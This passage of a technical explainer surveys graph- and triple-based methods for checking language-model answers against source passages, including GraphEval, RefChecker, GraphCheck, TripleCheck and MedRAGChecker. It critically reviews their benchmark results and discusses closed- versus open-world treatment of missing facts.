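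An entailment model then receives each triple along with the full source text and returns a probability that the triple is unsupported. If the probability exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval flags the whole answer and shows the user which triples failed. GraphCorrect, an extension described in the same paper, rewrites the flagged parts.

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on three collections of machine-written news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. SummEval has 1,600 summaries averaging 63 words, QAGS-C has 235 averaging 49 words, and QAGS-X has 239 averaging 18 words. The researchers ran three entailment models on the whole summaries and then on the triples extracted from them. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy before and after this split.

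| Entailment model | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0% → 71.5% | 63.5% → 72.2% | 75.5% → 75.2% |
| TRUE | 61.3% → 72.4% | 61.8% → 71.7% | 72.6% → 73.9% |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9% → 79.2% | 75.6% → 78.1% | 79.0% → 79.6% |

The average gain, weighted by the size of each collection, was 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. SummEval accounts for over three quarters of the weight. On the 18-word summaries the gain was close to zero. Sansford and colleagues suggest that such short texts rarely contain several facts to separate, and that building the graph may lose some of a sentence's nuance. The best model also gained the least on SummEval and QAGS-C.

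Some of the improvement may come from stricter flagging. An answer split into eight triples has eight chances to score above 0.5 and be flagged, instead of one. If an entailment model flags too few whole summaries, taking the worst of several scores will raise its balanced accuracy even if it is no more accurate on each triple. Comparing AUCs, which don't depend on a cut-off, would help separate this effect from better error detection, but Sansford and colleagues used only balanced accuracy.

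*Graphing the Truth* tested GraphEval+, which checks against source triples instead of the source text. On SummEval, GraphEval+ scored 53%, compared with 71.5% for GraphEval using the same HHEM model. But GraphEval+ also counted every failed extraction as a hallucination, which alone could explain much of the drop.

The same paper also evaluates checking sentences instead of triples, after replacing pronouns with names. This scored 67%, or 70% when the checker was also given the sentences on either side. It took about half an hour, compared with eight hours for GraphEval+. If these figures are comparable with those of Sansford and colleagues, simple sentence splitting achieves most of GraphEval's gain with HHEM.

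### RefChecker's labelled triples

RefChecker labels each triple supported, contradicted or not covered instead of returning a probability. Its extractor receives the user's question as well as the answer, because a short answer may make no sense alone. In one example, the answer is "11 years", and the extractor takes the person and the university from the question to complete the triple. If the question contains a false assumption, that assumption can enter the triple too. But the checker still has to find support for the triple in the passages, whereas HalluGraph can also count the question as evidence.

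To test the system, Hu and colleagues collected 2,100 answers from seven language models of 2023 or earlier, and annotators labelled about 11,000 triples from them. Two people labelled 23% of the triples and agreed on 95% of those. The 300 questions came in three equal groups:

- **No passages.** The models answered from memory, and the annotators compared the answers with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
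- **Retrieved passages.** The models received documents from a web search, some of them irrelevant. This is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.
- **Clean passages.** The models received a text known to be relevant, for example to summarise it.

On average, 25% of the triples in an answer contradicted the reference text when the models had no passages, 13% when they had retrieved passages and 6% when they had clean ones. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which models tended to hallucinate, so ordinary use would have produced lower rates even at the time.

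They also measured how well the extractors worked. In a human check of 30 answers, 97.4% of Claude 2's triples were faithful to the answer, and the triples covered 94.5% of the answers' claims. GPT-4's figures were 98.2% and 92.2%. Even the best extractors of the time therefore missed about one claim in 18, and those claims were not checked. Mistral 7B, a small open model, covered only 68.2% of the claims in a larger automatic test. After training on 10,000 answers, it covered 84.8%, close to Claude 2's 86.6%, and ran about four times as fast.

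### Triples compared with phrases, sentences and whole answers

Hu and colleagues ran seven checkers on the same answers at four levels of detail. They counted a whole answer as contradicted if any part was contradicted. If no part was contradicted but some part was not covered, they counted the answer as not covered. The table gives macro-$F_1$, the average of the $F_1$ scores for the three verdicts. "Phrases" are short statements like those in FActScore.

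| Checker | Whole answer | Sentences | Phrases | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9% | 52.0% | 50.2% | 55.2% |
| AlignScore | 46.1% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 | 55.9% | 56.7% | 47.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude 2 | 46.5% | 46.7% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| Best of three Mistral-based checkers | 48.9% | 54.3% | 52.3% | 59.8% |
| Average of all seven | 47.4% | 52.4% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The paper reports that checkers scored about 10 points higher with triples than with whole answers. The individual scores give a lead of 7.7 points across all seven checkers, or 9.9 without Claude 2, which did worse with triples than with whole answers. Every checker also did better with triples than with phrases. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between phrases, and argue that phrases are harder to define, which leads to worse extraction.

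GPT-4, the strongest checker on whole answers, gained only 2.9 points from checking triples instead. The comparison may also favour triples, because the annotators labelled triples rather than whole answers. The correct verdict on a whole answer was therefore derived from the verdicts on its triples, and could not reflect anything the extractor had missed.

The result for short claims has reversed with newer models. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, splitting claims into RefChecker's triples lowered Qwen3.5's $F_1$ in all four collections, by 3.6 to 6.2 points. One collection held news summaries, the kind of text on which GraphEval had helped the older entailment models.

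Triples still work well for scoring longer, simple texts. Liu and colleagues also used RefChecker's triples to score 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The share of supported triples correlated with human scores at 0.89, about the same as TriQua and slightly above VeriScore's 0.88. The test didn't include scoring the biographies without splitting them, so it doesn't show whether a current model needs the triples.

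### Marking the unsupported words

A rejected triple identifies which fact failed, but the fault may lie in only a few of its words. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking each part of a triple to the words it came from in the answer. Its extractor writes a series of facts, each adding a little to the one before. For example, it produces one triple with "China" and another with "northern China" from the sentence "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China". The source text mentions only China, so an entailment model accepts the first triple and rejects the second, and the program marks "northern" as unsupported.

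Applied to the bridge answer, the method could produce these facts:

1. (Kestrel Bridge, was closed in, 2016)
2. (Kestrel Bridge, was closed in, 2016 to all traffic)

The passage supports the first but not the second, so the program would mark "to all traffic" and leave the year alone.

Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well when several parts of a fact are wrong or depend on each other. Enoki located errors better than other detectors in two of three test collections. The results were mixed for simply judging each sentence, and an entailment model that read the sentence without splitting it could do well.

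### Checking against retrieved text

Retrieved passages are harder to use as evidence than a single clean document because they are longer and may be irrelevant or contradict each other. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had a macro-$F_1$ of 57.8% on triples from clean passages and 55.5% on triples from retrieved ones. AlignScore fell from 57.7% to 50.4%, and the trained Mistral checker that scored highest on clean passages fell from 62.9% to 47.6%. The Mistral checkers were trained on texts of under 100 tokens, while retrieved documents can have thousands.

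GPT-4's macro-$F_1$ was highest, at 66.1%, when the models had answered from memory and it had only one paragraph to check against. Part of the difference between settings comes from the mix of labels. Over half of the triples in the memory group were not covered by the paragraph, compared with about 13% of those from retrieved passages. Macro-$F_1$ counts all three verdicts equally, so mistakes on a rare verdict lower it sharply. GPT-4's accuracy was higher with retrieved passages (76.7%) than in the memory group (67.5%).

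Small checkers can't process long texts at once, so RefChecker splits the source into pieces of about 200 tokens and combines the results. Enoki's program uses larger pieces that overlap by one sentence, and keeps each fact's highest support score across all the pieces. If a fact depends on two sentences that are far apart, there may be no single piece that supports it. For example, the passage about the Kestrel Bridge names it only in the first sentence, so a piece containing only the third would not show which bridge closed to lorries.

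The checker also needs a rule for conflicting passages. Under RefChecker's prompt, the checker accepts a triple if any passage supports it, even if another contradicts it. *Beyond Questions* (2026), on measuring language models' knowledge, uses the same three verdicts, but its judge is instructed to answer "cannot be determined" if the evidence conflicts. Suppose a second retrieved passage wrongly says that the 2016 closure applied to all traffic. RefChecker's rule would accept the claim in the bridge answer, while the rule in *Beyond Questions* would leave it undecided. RefChecker's rule suits a developer who only wants to know whether the answer came from the passages, but the other rule is safer if users will treat a passed check as a sign that the answer is reliable.

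### Checkers that judge from their own knowledge

A language model's memorised knowledge can affect its verdicts when it is used as a checker. RefChecker's prompt includes an instruction not to use this knowledge, but Hu and colleagues found that the instruction was not enough to prevent this.

Annotators had labelled 2,622 triples as not covered by the source. Claude 2 gave the same label to only 226 (9%), and labelled 1,830 as contradicted and 566 as supported. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's own knowledge, though it may also have treated missing information as a contradiction. Labelling an uncovered triple as contradicted does no harm if the developer treats both labels as unsupported. The 566 triples labelled as supported, more than a fifth of the total, are the more serious errors.

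They then ran a more direct test. For each triple, a language model replaced the relevant subject or object in the source with "####", so that the text should no longer support or contradict the triple. A checker that relied only on the source would label the triple "not covered". The table gives the verdicts on triples from GPT-3.5's answers when the source was retrieved passages.

| Checker | Supported | Contradicted | Not covered (expected) |
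|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.5% | 6.7% | 34.8% |
| Claude 2 | 60.3% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 9.4% | 10.6% | 80.0% |

RoBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model, gave the expected verdict far more often than the two large language models. Hu and colleagues suggest that it may be less able to draw on memorised facts. But the masking was automatic and may have missed some mentions, and a capable reader can sometimes guess a hidden name from context. GPT-4 also gave the expected verdict more often with clean passages, 56.4% of the time. The test therefore shows that large models fill in gaps, but not how often they do so from memory.

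Newer models are much better at following a source that conflicts with what they have learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as graders. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to judge whether the two answers matched. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one, for example changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to a random person or to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The grader was still supposed to accept a candidate that matched the new reference and reject one that gave the old answer.

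The table shows accuracy before and after the swap on SciQ, a set of science questions that produced some of the largest drops.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o did no better than a grader that rejected every candidate, which would score 50%. The worst errors came when the grader rejected a candidate that matched the false reference. When Lee and colleagues chose false references that agreed with mistakes in a grader's memorised knowledge, the drop in score almost vanished. This is good evidence that conflict with memorised knowledge caused the errors.

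Larger models were not reliably better, and prompting helped only partly. With random replacements, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

Graders ignored the reference most often on facts that never change, presumably because they had learned those facts well. Augenstein's group found the reverse for models that write answers: doctored passages swayed them more easily on such facts. Both results may be right because the tasks differ, but they make it hard to predict which facts a checker will get wrong.

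GPT-5's small drops suggest that the problem has become much less serious for recent reasoning models, at least in this kind of test. But Lee and colleagues used short reference answers that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model may have learned a true fact that the passages don't mention. If the Kestrel Bridge were real and 240 metres long, a checker might accept that length from memory when no passage gives it, even if it would follow a passage that gave a different length.

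### Giving the checker both text and graphs

A developer can also build graphs of both texts and give them to the checker along with the texts. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph neural network, a model that turns a graph into a list of numbers. The procedure has four steps.

**1. Extract the graphs.** A language model extracts triples from the claim $C$ and the source document $D$. Another model turns each entity and relation name into a vector. Entity $i$ starts with the vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the relation from entity $j$ to entity $i$ has the vector $\mathbf{e}_{ji}$.

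**2. Pass information along the edges.** In each layer $l$, the network updates every entity's vector with information from its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$:

$$\mathbf{v}_i^{l+1} = \text{UPDATE}\left(\mathbf{v}_i^l, \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \text{MESSAGE}\left(\mathbf{v}_j^l, \mathbf{e}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

In the bridge graph, information about Reyes Ferries reaches the ferry in the first layer and can reach the bridge in the second. Unlike the kernel in KEA Explain, the network also uses the relations, so "ran" and "built" produce different results.

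**3. Summarise each graph.** After the last layer $L$, the network combines the vectors of all $n$ entities, essentially by adding them up:

$$\mathbf{h}_g = \text{READOUT}\left(\{\mathbf{v}_i^L\}_{i=1,\dots,n}\right)$$

A projector then converts each graph's result into a form the checking model can take as input, written $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_g^C$ for the claim and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_g^D$ for the document.

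**4. Give a verdict.** The checking model, a language model, receives both graph summaries along with $\mathbf{h}_t$, the encoded text of the claim and the document:

$$y = \text{LLM}\left(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_g^C, \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_g^D, \mathbf{h}_t\right)$$

The verdict $y$ is either "support" or "unsupport". The language model is frozen, so training changes only the weights of the parts that process the graphs. The training set has 14,000 synthetic examples made from MiniCheck's training data.

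GraphCheck gives one verdict on the whole claim, so it doesn't show which fact failed. Chen and colleagues explain the verdict using the graph network's attention weights, which show which edges most influenced the graph summary. In a case about a Moderna vaccine, the edges with high weights concerned the official who had recommended pausing its use. But the weights describe only the graph network, and the language model may have based its verdict on the text.

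### GraphCheck's results

Chen and colleagues tested GraphCheck on seven collections. The table gives balanced accuracy, with Llama 3.3 70B as the frozen model. The second column gives the average number of words in the document and the claim.

| Collection | Words | Llama alone | GraphCheck | MiniCheck | GraphEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-XSum | 324 / 23 | 60.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
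| AggreFact-CNN | 500 / 55 | 53.5% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| SummEval | 359 / 63 | 57.6% | 67.3% | 74.8% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| ExpertQA | 432 / 26 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.8% |
| COVID-Fact | 72 / 12 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 60.7% | 73.8% |
| SciFact | 249 / 12 | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.1% | 68.4% | 87.2% |
| PubHealth | 77 / 14 | 76.9% | 73.6% | 66.3% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Average | | 65.3% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 65.1% | 73.6% |

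GraphCheck had a higher average than MiniCheck and GraphEval, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did even better using only the text. All the language models in the table date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison is still useful because it shows a stronger model without graphs outperforming a weaker one with them.

GraphCheck scored 6.0 to 12.8 points higher than Llama alone on the four collections with the longest documents. It scored only 2.5 points higher on COVID-Fact and 3.3 points lower on PubHealth, both of which have documents under 80 words. Chen and colleagues think that the model already handles short texts well and that the graph can interfere. Even the long documents average at most 500 words, so the results provide little evidence of how GraphCheck would perform on the many pages a search can return.

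Long claims were also difficult. On AggreFact-CNN and SummEval, where claims average over 50 words, GraphCheck scored lower than both MiniCheck and GraphEval. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extractor lost details when it turned these longer texts into triples.

The gains over Llama alone may not all come from the graphs, because GraphCheck was trained for this task and Llama was not. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues would have had to train a similar add-on without graphs. The nearest comparison is MiniCheck, which was trained on the same kind of data and uses only text. GraphCheck beats it by 3.0 points, but it also uses a far larger language model.

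The average also combines scores from two versions of the graph network. A separate comparison in the paper shows that a graph attention network produced the scores for AggreFact-XSum and ExpertQA, while a graph transformer produced those for AggreFact-CNN and SummEval. A developer would have to choose one version before seeing the results, and using the attention network throughout would lower the average to about 70.4%, assuming the three medical scores stayed the same.

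Chen and colleagues also adapted GraphRAG, a graph-based search system, to the task. They stored the triples from both texts, and GPT-4o retrieved the relevant ones and gave a verdict. Average accuracy was 70.6%, almost the same as the 70.1% that GPT-4o achieved by reading the text. But accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points on the three collections of news summaries and rose on the other four, by as much as 10 points on COVID-Fact. GraphCheck shows nearly the opposite pattern, with its largest gains on the news summaries. This may be because GraphCheck's model still had the full articles, while GPT-4o depended on the information kept in the triples.

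GraphCheck is cheap to run once the graphs exist. On ExpertQA, it took 0.68 seconds per claim and cost under a dollar in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8.2 seconds and cost $7.20. Chen and colleagues count one model call per claim for GraphCheck, which can't include the calls that extract the two graphs. GraphEval needed nine calls to its small entailment model but took only 0.51 seconds.

### The missing "Saturday"

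Giving the checker the full text does not always prevent errors caused by a bad graph. Chen and colleagues compared four extractors' graphs for a case about a cancelled exam, in which the word "Saturday" mattered. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 left "Saturday" out of the claim's graph. In this case the omission did little harm, because the claim was short and the checker could still read the word in its text.

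The document's graph mattered more. When Llama 8B extracted it, the graph omitted both "Saturday" and the reason for the cancellation, and GraphCheck gave the wrong verdict. The other three extractors kept these details in their graphs, and the verdict was right. The checker had the document's full text each time. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that details are harder to find in a long text, so the model relies more on the graph and is misled when the graph is incomplete.

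This is only one case, and the extractor that failed was a small model from 2024. But the same thing could happen with the Kestrel Bridge if the document's graph contained the triple (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016) and the checker gave that triple more weight than the word "lorries" in the passage. GraphEval and RefChecker avoid this risk because they don't build a graph of the source.

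## When the passages do not mention a fact

The answer about the fictional Kestrel Bridge gives its length as 240 metres, but neither the passage nor the context graph contains a length. A checker would call the claim "not covered". That verdict doesn't explain why the fact is missing, and there are at least four possible reasons:

| Why the triple is missing | Example | Unsupported content? | Remedy |
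|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Reyes Ferries built the bridge. | Yes | Correct the answer |
| The search missed the right passage | An engineering report in the collection gives the length, but the retriever did not return it. | Yes | Improve the search |
| The extractor dropped the fact | The bridge closed to lorries, but the graph has only the year. | No | Check the text as well |
| The sources are silent on a true fact | The bridge is 240 metres long, but no document in the collection gives its length. | Yes | Add a source or remove the claim |

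Only the dropped fact is a false alarm, because in the other three cases the model went beyond its passages.

### Closed-world and open-world readings

A statement missing from a graph is false under the closed-world reading, but may be true or false under the open-world reading. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no link between the actor Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world reading, the missing link means that Nimoy was definitely not in the film. The open-world reading, under which he may or may not have been, is safer because film data often lists only the main actors.

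If $K$ is the graph and $K^i$ is the set of all true statements, the closed-world reading is:

$$(s,p,o) \notin K \Rightarrow (s,p,o) \notin K^i$$

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes an intermediate reading, the partial completeness assumption, under which a graph that gives at least one object for a subject and relation is assumed to give all of them. This works for the bridge's opening year, because a graph that contains 1932 then rules out 1952. It works less well for designers. If Okafor had a partner whom the extractor missed, a true claim about the partner would be judged false.

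The local closed-world reading avoids this by having the developer list the relations that a source covers completely. It treats a missing statement as false for those relations and as unknown for all others. For example, a lease might name every tenant but not everyone who has visited the building.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) turn the two main readings into rules for checking claims. The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. The open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. The 240-metre figure would fail the first rule and pass the second.

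The closed-world rule suits checking whether an answer sticks to its passages, because a claim they don't support should fail. Checking whether an answer is true should use the open-world rule unless the source is known to be complete, because a context graph is built from only a few passages. The open-world rule also suits a tool that should warn users only when an answer directly conflicts with the source.

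### Getting a model to follow the chosen reading

A stricter instruction does not necessarily make a checker more accurate. Liu, Rao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the open-world and closed-world rules, each with and without a step that splits the claim into parts. The stricter versions rejected more bad claims but also more good ones. All the results lay along a single trade-off curve, so the instructions changed how readily the model rejected claims but not how well it told good claims from bad ones.

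Like the claim about the bridge's closure, the false claims in this test had a correct prominent part, such as the year 2016 in the bridge answer, and a less obvious part that was wrong. All eight commercial models in the study caught a smaller share of these than of ordinary false claims. On clinical trial reports, Gemini 3.0 Flash caught 73.9% of them, compared with 86.6% of ordinary false claims, and GPT-5.4 caught 88.7%, compared with 94.1%.

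*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested the readings more directly by keeping the facts the same and changing only the rule for missing information. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and been approved. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The answer to whether it may go live is "unknown" under the open-world reading and "no" under the closed-world one. Under the local reading, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists permission to go live as a complete relation.

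The test covered six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. In the 192 scenarios where the reading affects the answer, the share answered correctly under all three readings ranged from 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. The local reading was the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro always treated a missing fact as unknown when the relation was open, but it correctly treated a missing fact as false in only 62.2% of cases where the prompt declared the relation complete.

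Some models made the opposite mistake. In a version with one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as proof that a claim was false in 29.7% of the relevant cases. The scenarios come from templates and state the rule explicitly, so real documents, which rarely state how complete they are, would probably be harder.

### TripleCheck

A second source can help to separate true claims from false ones when the passages are silent. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, describe a system from the drug company Novo Nordisk that checks biomedical answers against both the retrieved passages and a large outside graph:

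1. **Extract triples.** GPT-4.1 splits the answer into triples, and a second program finds biomedical entities and relations from a fixed list. The system merges the results and links the entities to the outside graph.
2. **Check the passages.** The system also extracts triples from the passages. If one is identical to the answer's triple, the claim has support. Otherwise, a language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
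3. **Check the outside graph.** The system looks for the triple or a close variant. If there is none, it finds documents that mention both entities and has the language model judge those.
4. **Combine the results.** Each triple goes into one of four categories.

Step 2 guards against information lost during extraction, because the checker goes back to the text when a triple is missing. It does not catch a false match between two triples that have both lost the same detail.

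The four categories are:

| | Outside graph supports it | Outside graph does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support it** | Fully supported | Supported by context only |
| **Passages do not** | Supported by KG only | Unsupported |

"KG" stands for knowledge graph. Two other flags mark triples that the passages contradict and triples that the outside graph contradicts. González and colleagues treat "supported by KG only" as a sign that the search or the citations missed something, and "supported by context only" as a possible new finding or a gap in the graph.

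They tested TripleCheck on the development set of SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. To match SciFact's three labels, they counted a claim as supported if the passages backed all its triples and nothing contradicted them, and as refuted if anything contradicted a triple. TripleCheck's $F_1$ was 0.70. Two entailment models that read only the text did better, at 0.74 and 0.79, and two others scored 0.40 and 0.63. None of the five was trained on SciFact.

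This score barely measures the outside graph's contribution, because a claim backed only by the graph could not count as supported. The contribution shows up in a separate analysis, where about 10% of SciFact's unsupported or contradicted claims fell into "supported by KG only". One such claim was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid. This is well established, but the abstract paired with the claim doesn't support it.

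When the passages do not mention a claim, González and colleagues recommend finding a source for it instead of calling it false. That is sensible advice for a researcher, but the claim is still unsupported.

One biomedical researcher also reviewed 30 SciFact claims with TripleCheck's output, then completed a questionnaire and an interview. The researcher found it easier to decide which parts of a claim to trust, and noticed that some claims labelled as supported in SciFact had no support in their abstracts. Very detailed explanations risked overwhelming non-specialists. González and colleagues call this feedback preliminary. They did not measure whether TripleCheck made the researcher faster or more accurate, and a single reviewer can't show how others would use it.

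The expert also considered the outside graph more objective. That trust may be misplaced, because programs built the graph by extracting relations from papers, patents and trial records, and they make the same kinds of error as the programs that build context graphs. The graph is also proprietary, so outside researchers can't measure its error rate.

### MedRAGChecker

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combine the evidence from the text and an outside graph into one score. Three small medical language models, trained to imitate GPT-4.1, estimate the probability $p$ that the passages support a claim. A second program gives the claim a plausibility score $s$ based on the graph. The basic rule is a weighted average on the log-odds scale:

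$$P^\star = \sigma\big(\beta \cdot \text{logit}(p) + (1-\beta) \cdot \text{logit}(s)\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability, and $\beta$ is the weight of the text. If the program can't link the claim to the graph, it uses $p$ alone.

With this rule, a claim that the passages don't support can still pass because of an outside graph. If $p$ is 0.3, $s$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.7, the result is 0.52, just above the recommended cut-off of 0.5. Ji and colleagues therefore also tested a gated version that uses the graph only if $p$ is above 0.7 and $s$ is below 0.3, and otherwise relies on the text alone. The gated rule can lower a claim's score but never raise it, so it is better suited to checking claims against the passages.

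The paper's main example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. This is false, because aspirin can give these children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. The retrieved text doesn't mention this risk, and the text score is 0.93. The graph score is 0.05, so the gate opens, and the paper gives a combined score of 0.18.

But with the recommended $\beta$ of 0.7, the formula gives 0.72 for these two scores, so the dangerous claim passes. A result of 0.18 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.26. The recommended settings also rescale the graph scores, which could change the result, but the example doesn't mention that step.

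Ji and colleagues compared two graphs. DRKG, built for finding new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 entities and covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims they checked. BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies and classifications, covered 94.2%. They report that the share of claims labelled contradicted, which they call the hallucination rate, was 29.2% with text alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. They attribute the nine-point gap between the graphs to coverage and conclude that coverage determines the quality of the check.

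Their own detailed results support this much less strongly. The averages for text alone and DRKG include a fourth answer-writing model, which Ji and colleagues say they excluded because its output was faulty. The nine-point comparison also sets BioPortal with the gate against DRKG without it. This table gives the averages for the three main models:

| Check | Claims labelled contradicted, small checkers | Claims labelled contradicted, GPT-4.1 |
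|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| DRKG, no gate | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| BioPortal, no gate | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| BioPortal, with gate | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Without the gate, the gap between the graphs is 0.7 points with the small checkers and 3.7 with GPT-4.1. The program also uses a different scoring method for each graph. It uses embeddings for DRKG, and it looks up listed properties and shared categories for BioPortal. Ji and colleagues note that most DRKG scores fall below 0.3, which suggests that the scoring method lowers the scores of many claims regardless of coverage.

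A graph may contain both entities in a true claim but lack the relation between them. If the program then gives the claim a low score, it is applying the closed-world reading, which treats a missing fact as false, to an incomplete graph. Links to the wrong entity are another problem. In a human check of DRKG links, 78% of subjects and 76% of objects were linked to the right concept.

A lower hallucination rate is also not necessarily an improvement, because a checker that never labelled any claim as contradicted would score 0%. The gated rule only lowers support scores, so it should not increase the share of supported claims, but that share rose by 1.8 to 7.3 points with the small checkers. A separate step that converts scores into labels may have caused the increase.

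Human judgements are better evidence. Two annotators judged 86 claims on which, according to the paper, adding the graph had changed the verdict. The combined check agreed with them 69.8% of the time and the text-only check 63.4%, a difference of five or six claims. But these percentages add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if the two checks disagreed on every claim, because at most one of them could match the annotators each time. Either the sample includes claims on which the verdict did not change, or one of the figures is wrong. The annotators also judged from the passages alone, so the study doesn't show whether the graph helps to detect claims that are medically false.

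### Finding where a check went wrong

A fact-checker can also return "not enough information" when it has the right passage in front of it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims through each stage of a check. Of these claims, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The study separates these stages:

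- **Retrieval** finds passages that might be relevant.
- **Search control** decides what to search for and whether to search again.
- **Selection** picks up to eight passages for the judge.
- **Judgement** produces a verdict, and fixed rules can then change it to "not enough information".

The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave the system small stores containing only evidence chosen by human annotators, so that finding it was easy. They then repeated the test with all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. The table shows the errors on claims that had annotated evidence, using one search per claim:

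| Where the error arose | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, the search found the complete evidence for all 62 of these claims, and in 90% of the errors all of it had reached the judge. With the full collections, evidence was missing or not retrieved in 72% of the errors, though this may not have caused all of them, because other pages might have contained enough information. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, the researchers counted evidence as found if the system had retrieved some part of every cited page, even the wrong part.

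With the small stores, 33 claims were labelled "not enough information" although the judge had complete evidence for a definite verdict. The judge gave no definite verdict in 15 cases, and the fixed rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. One of those 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly rejected this in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

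The rules were meant to block verdicts without evidence, but on AVeriTeC they reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. One rule required proof of who said something whenever a claim contained a word such as "declared". It blocked a correct verdict on a claim that the first coronavirus case in a county "had been declared" by a certain date.

The judge was too confident on other claims. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Of its 51 errors with all of Wikipedia, 48 were definite verdicts. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store had nothing on the subject, while the full Wikipedia had related pages. Related text may make a model more likely to give a definite verdict. For example, it might rule on a claim about the Kestrel Bridge's length because it has a passage about the bridge, even if the passage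 doesn't mention the length. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the definite verdicts were justified, so some of the labels may be wrong instead.

A more elaborate way of searching did not recover the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches was right on 54.2% of 714 further Wikipedia claims, compared with 55.7% for a single search. The agent made about nine calls to the model per claim.

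The study also tested a graph as a search aid. The program matched entities in the claim to a graph of the small stores, followed paths of up to two edges and added the source passages to the candidates. For all 293 claims, the judge received the same passages as it did without the graph. The graph had almost no chance to help because there was so little text to search. The researchers did not build a graph for the full collections, so the study doesn't show whether graphs improve a difficult search. It also doesn't measure how much information is lost when triples are extracted from text, because the judge never read the triples.

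### Passages that conflict or are wrong

If a second retrieved passage gives the bridge's opening year as 1934, a merged context graph will contain both (Kestrel Bridge, opened in, 1932) and (Kestrel Bridge, opened in, 1934). An answer with either year will match. A graph is a set of triples, so it stores each one once and doesn't show how many passages gave each year.

Keeping a list of source passages with each triple would restore that information. A program could then flag any relation that should have a single value but has two. But counting passages is an unreliable way to settle such a conflict, because many may contain the same copied mistake.

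Existing systems handle conflicts between passages poorly. TripleCheck has a flag for claims that any passage contradicts, but as described, its language model looks for contradictions only if there is no identical triple. If one passage gives the year as 1932 and another as 1934, a claim with either year would count as supported, without a warning. MedRAGChecker instructs GPT-4.1 to answer "entail" if at least one passage supports the claim and "contradict" if at least one states the opposite. The instructions don't cover a claim that meets both conditions.

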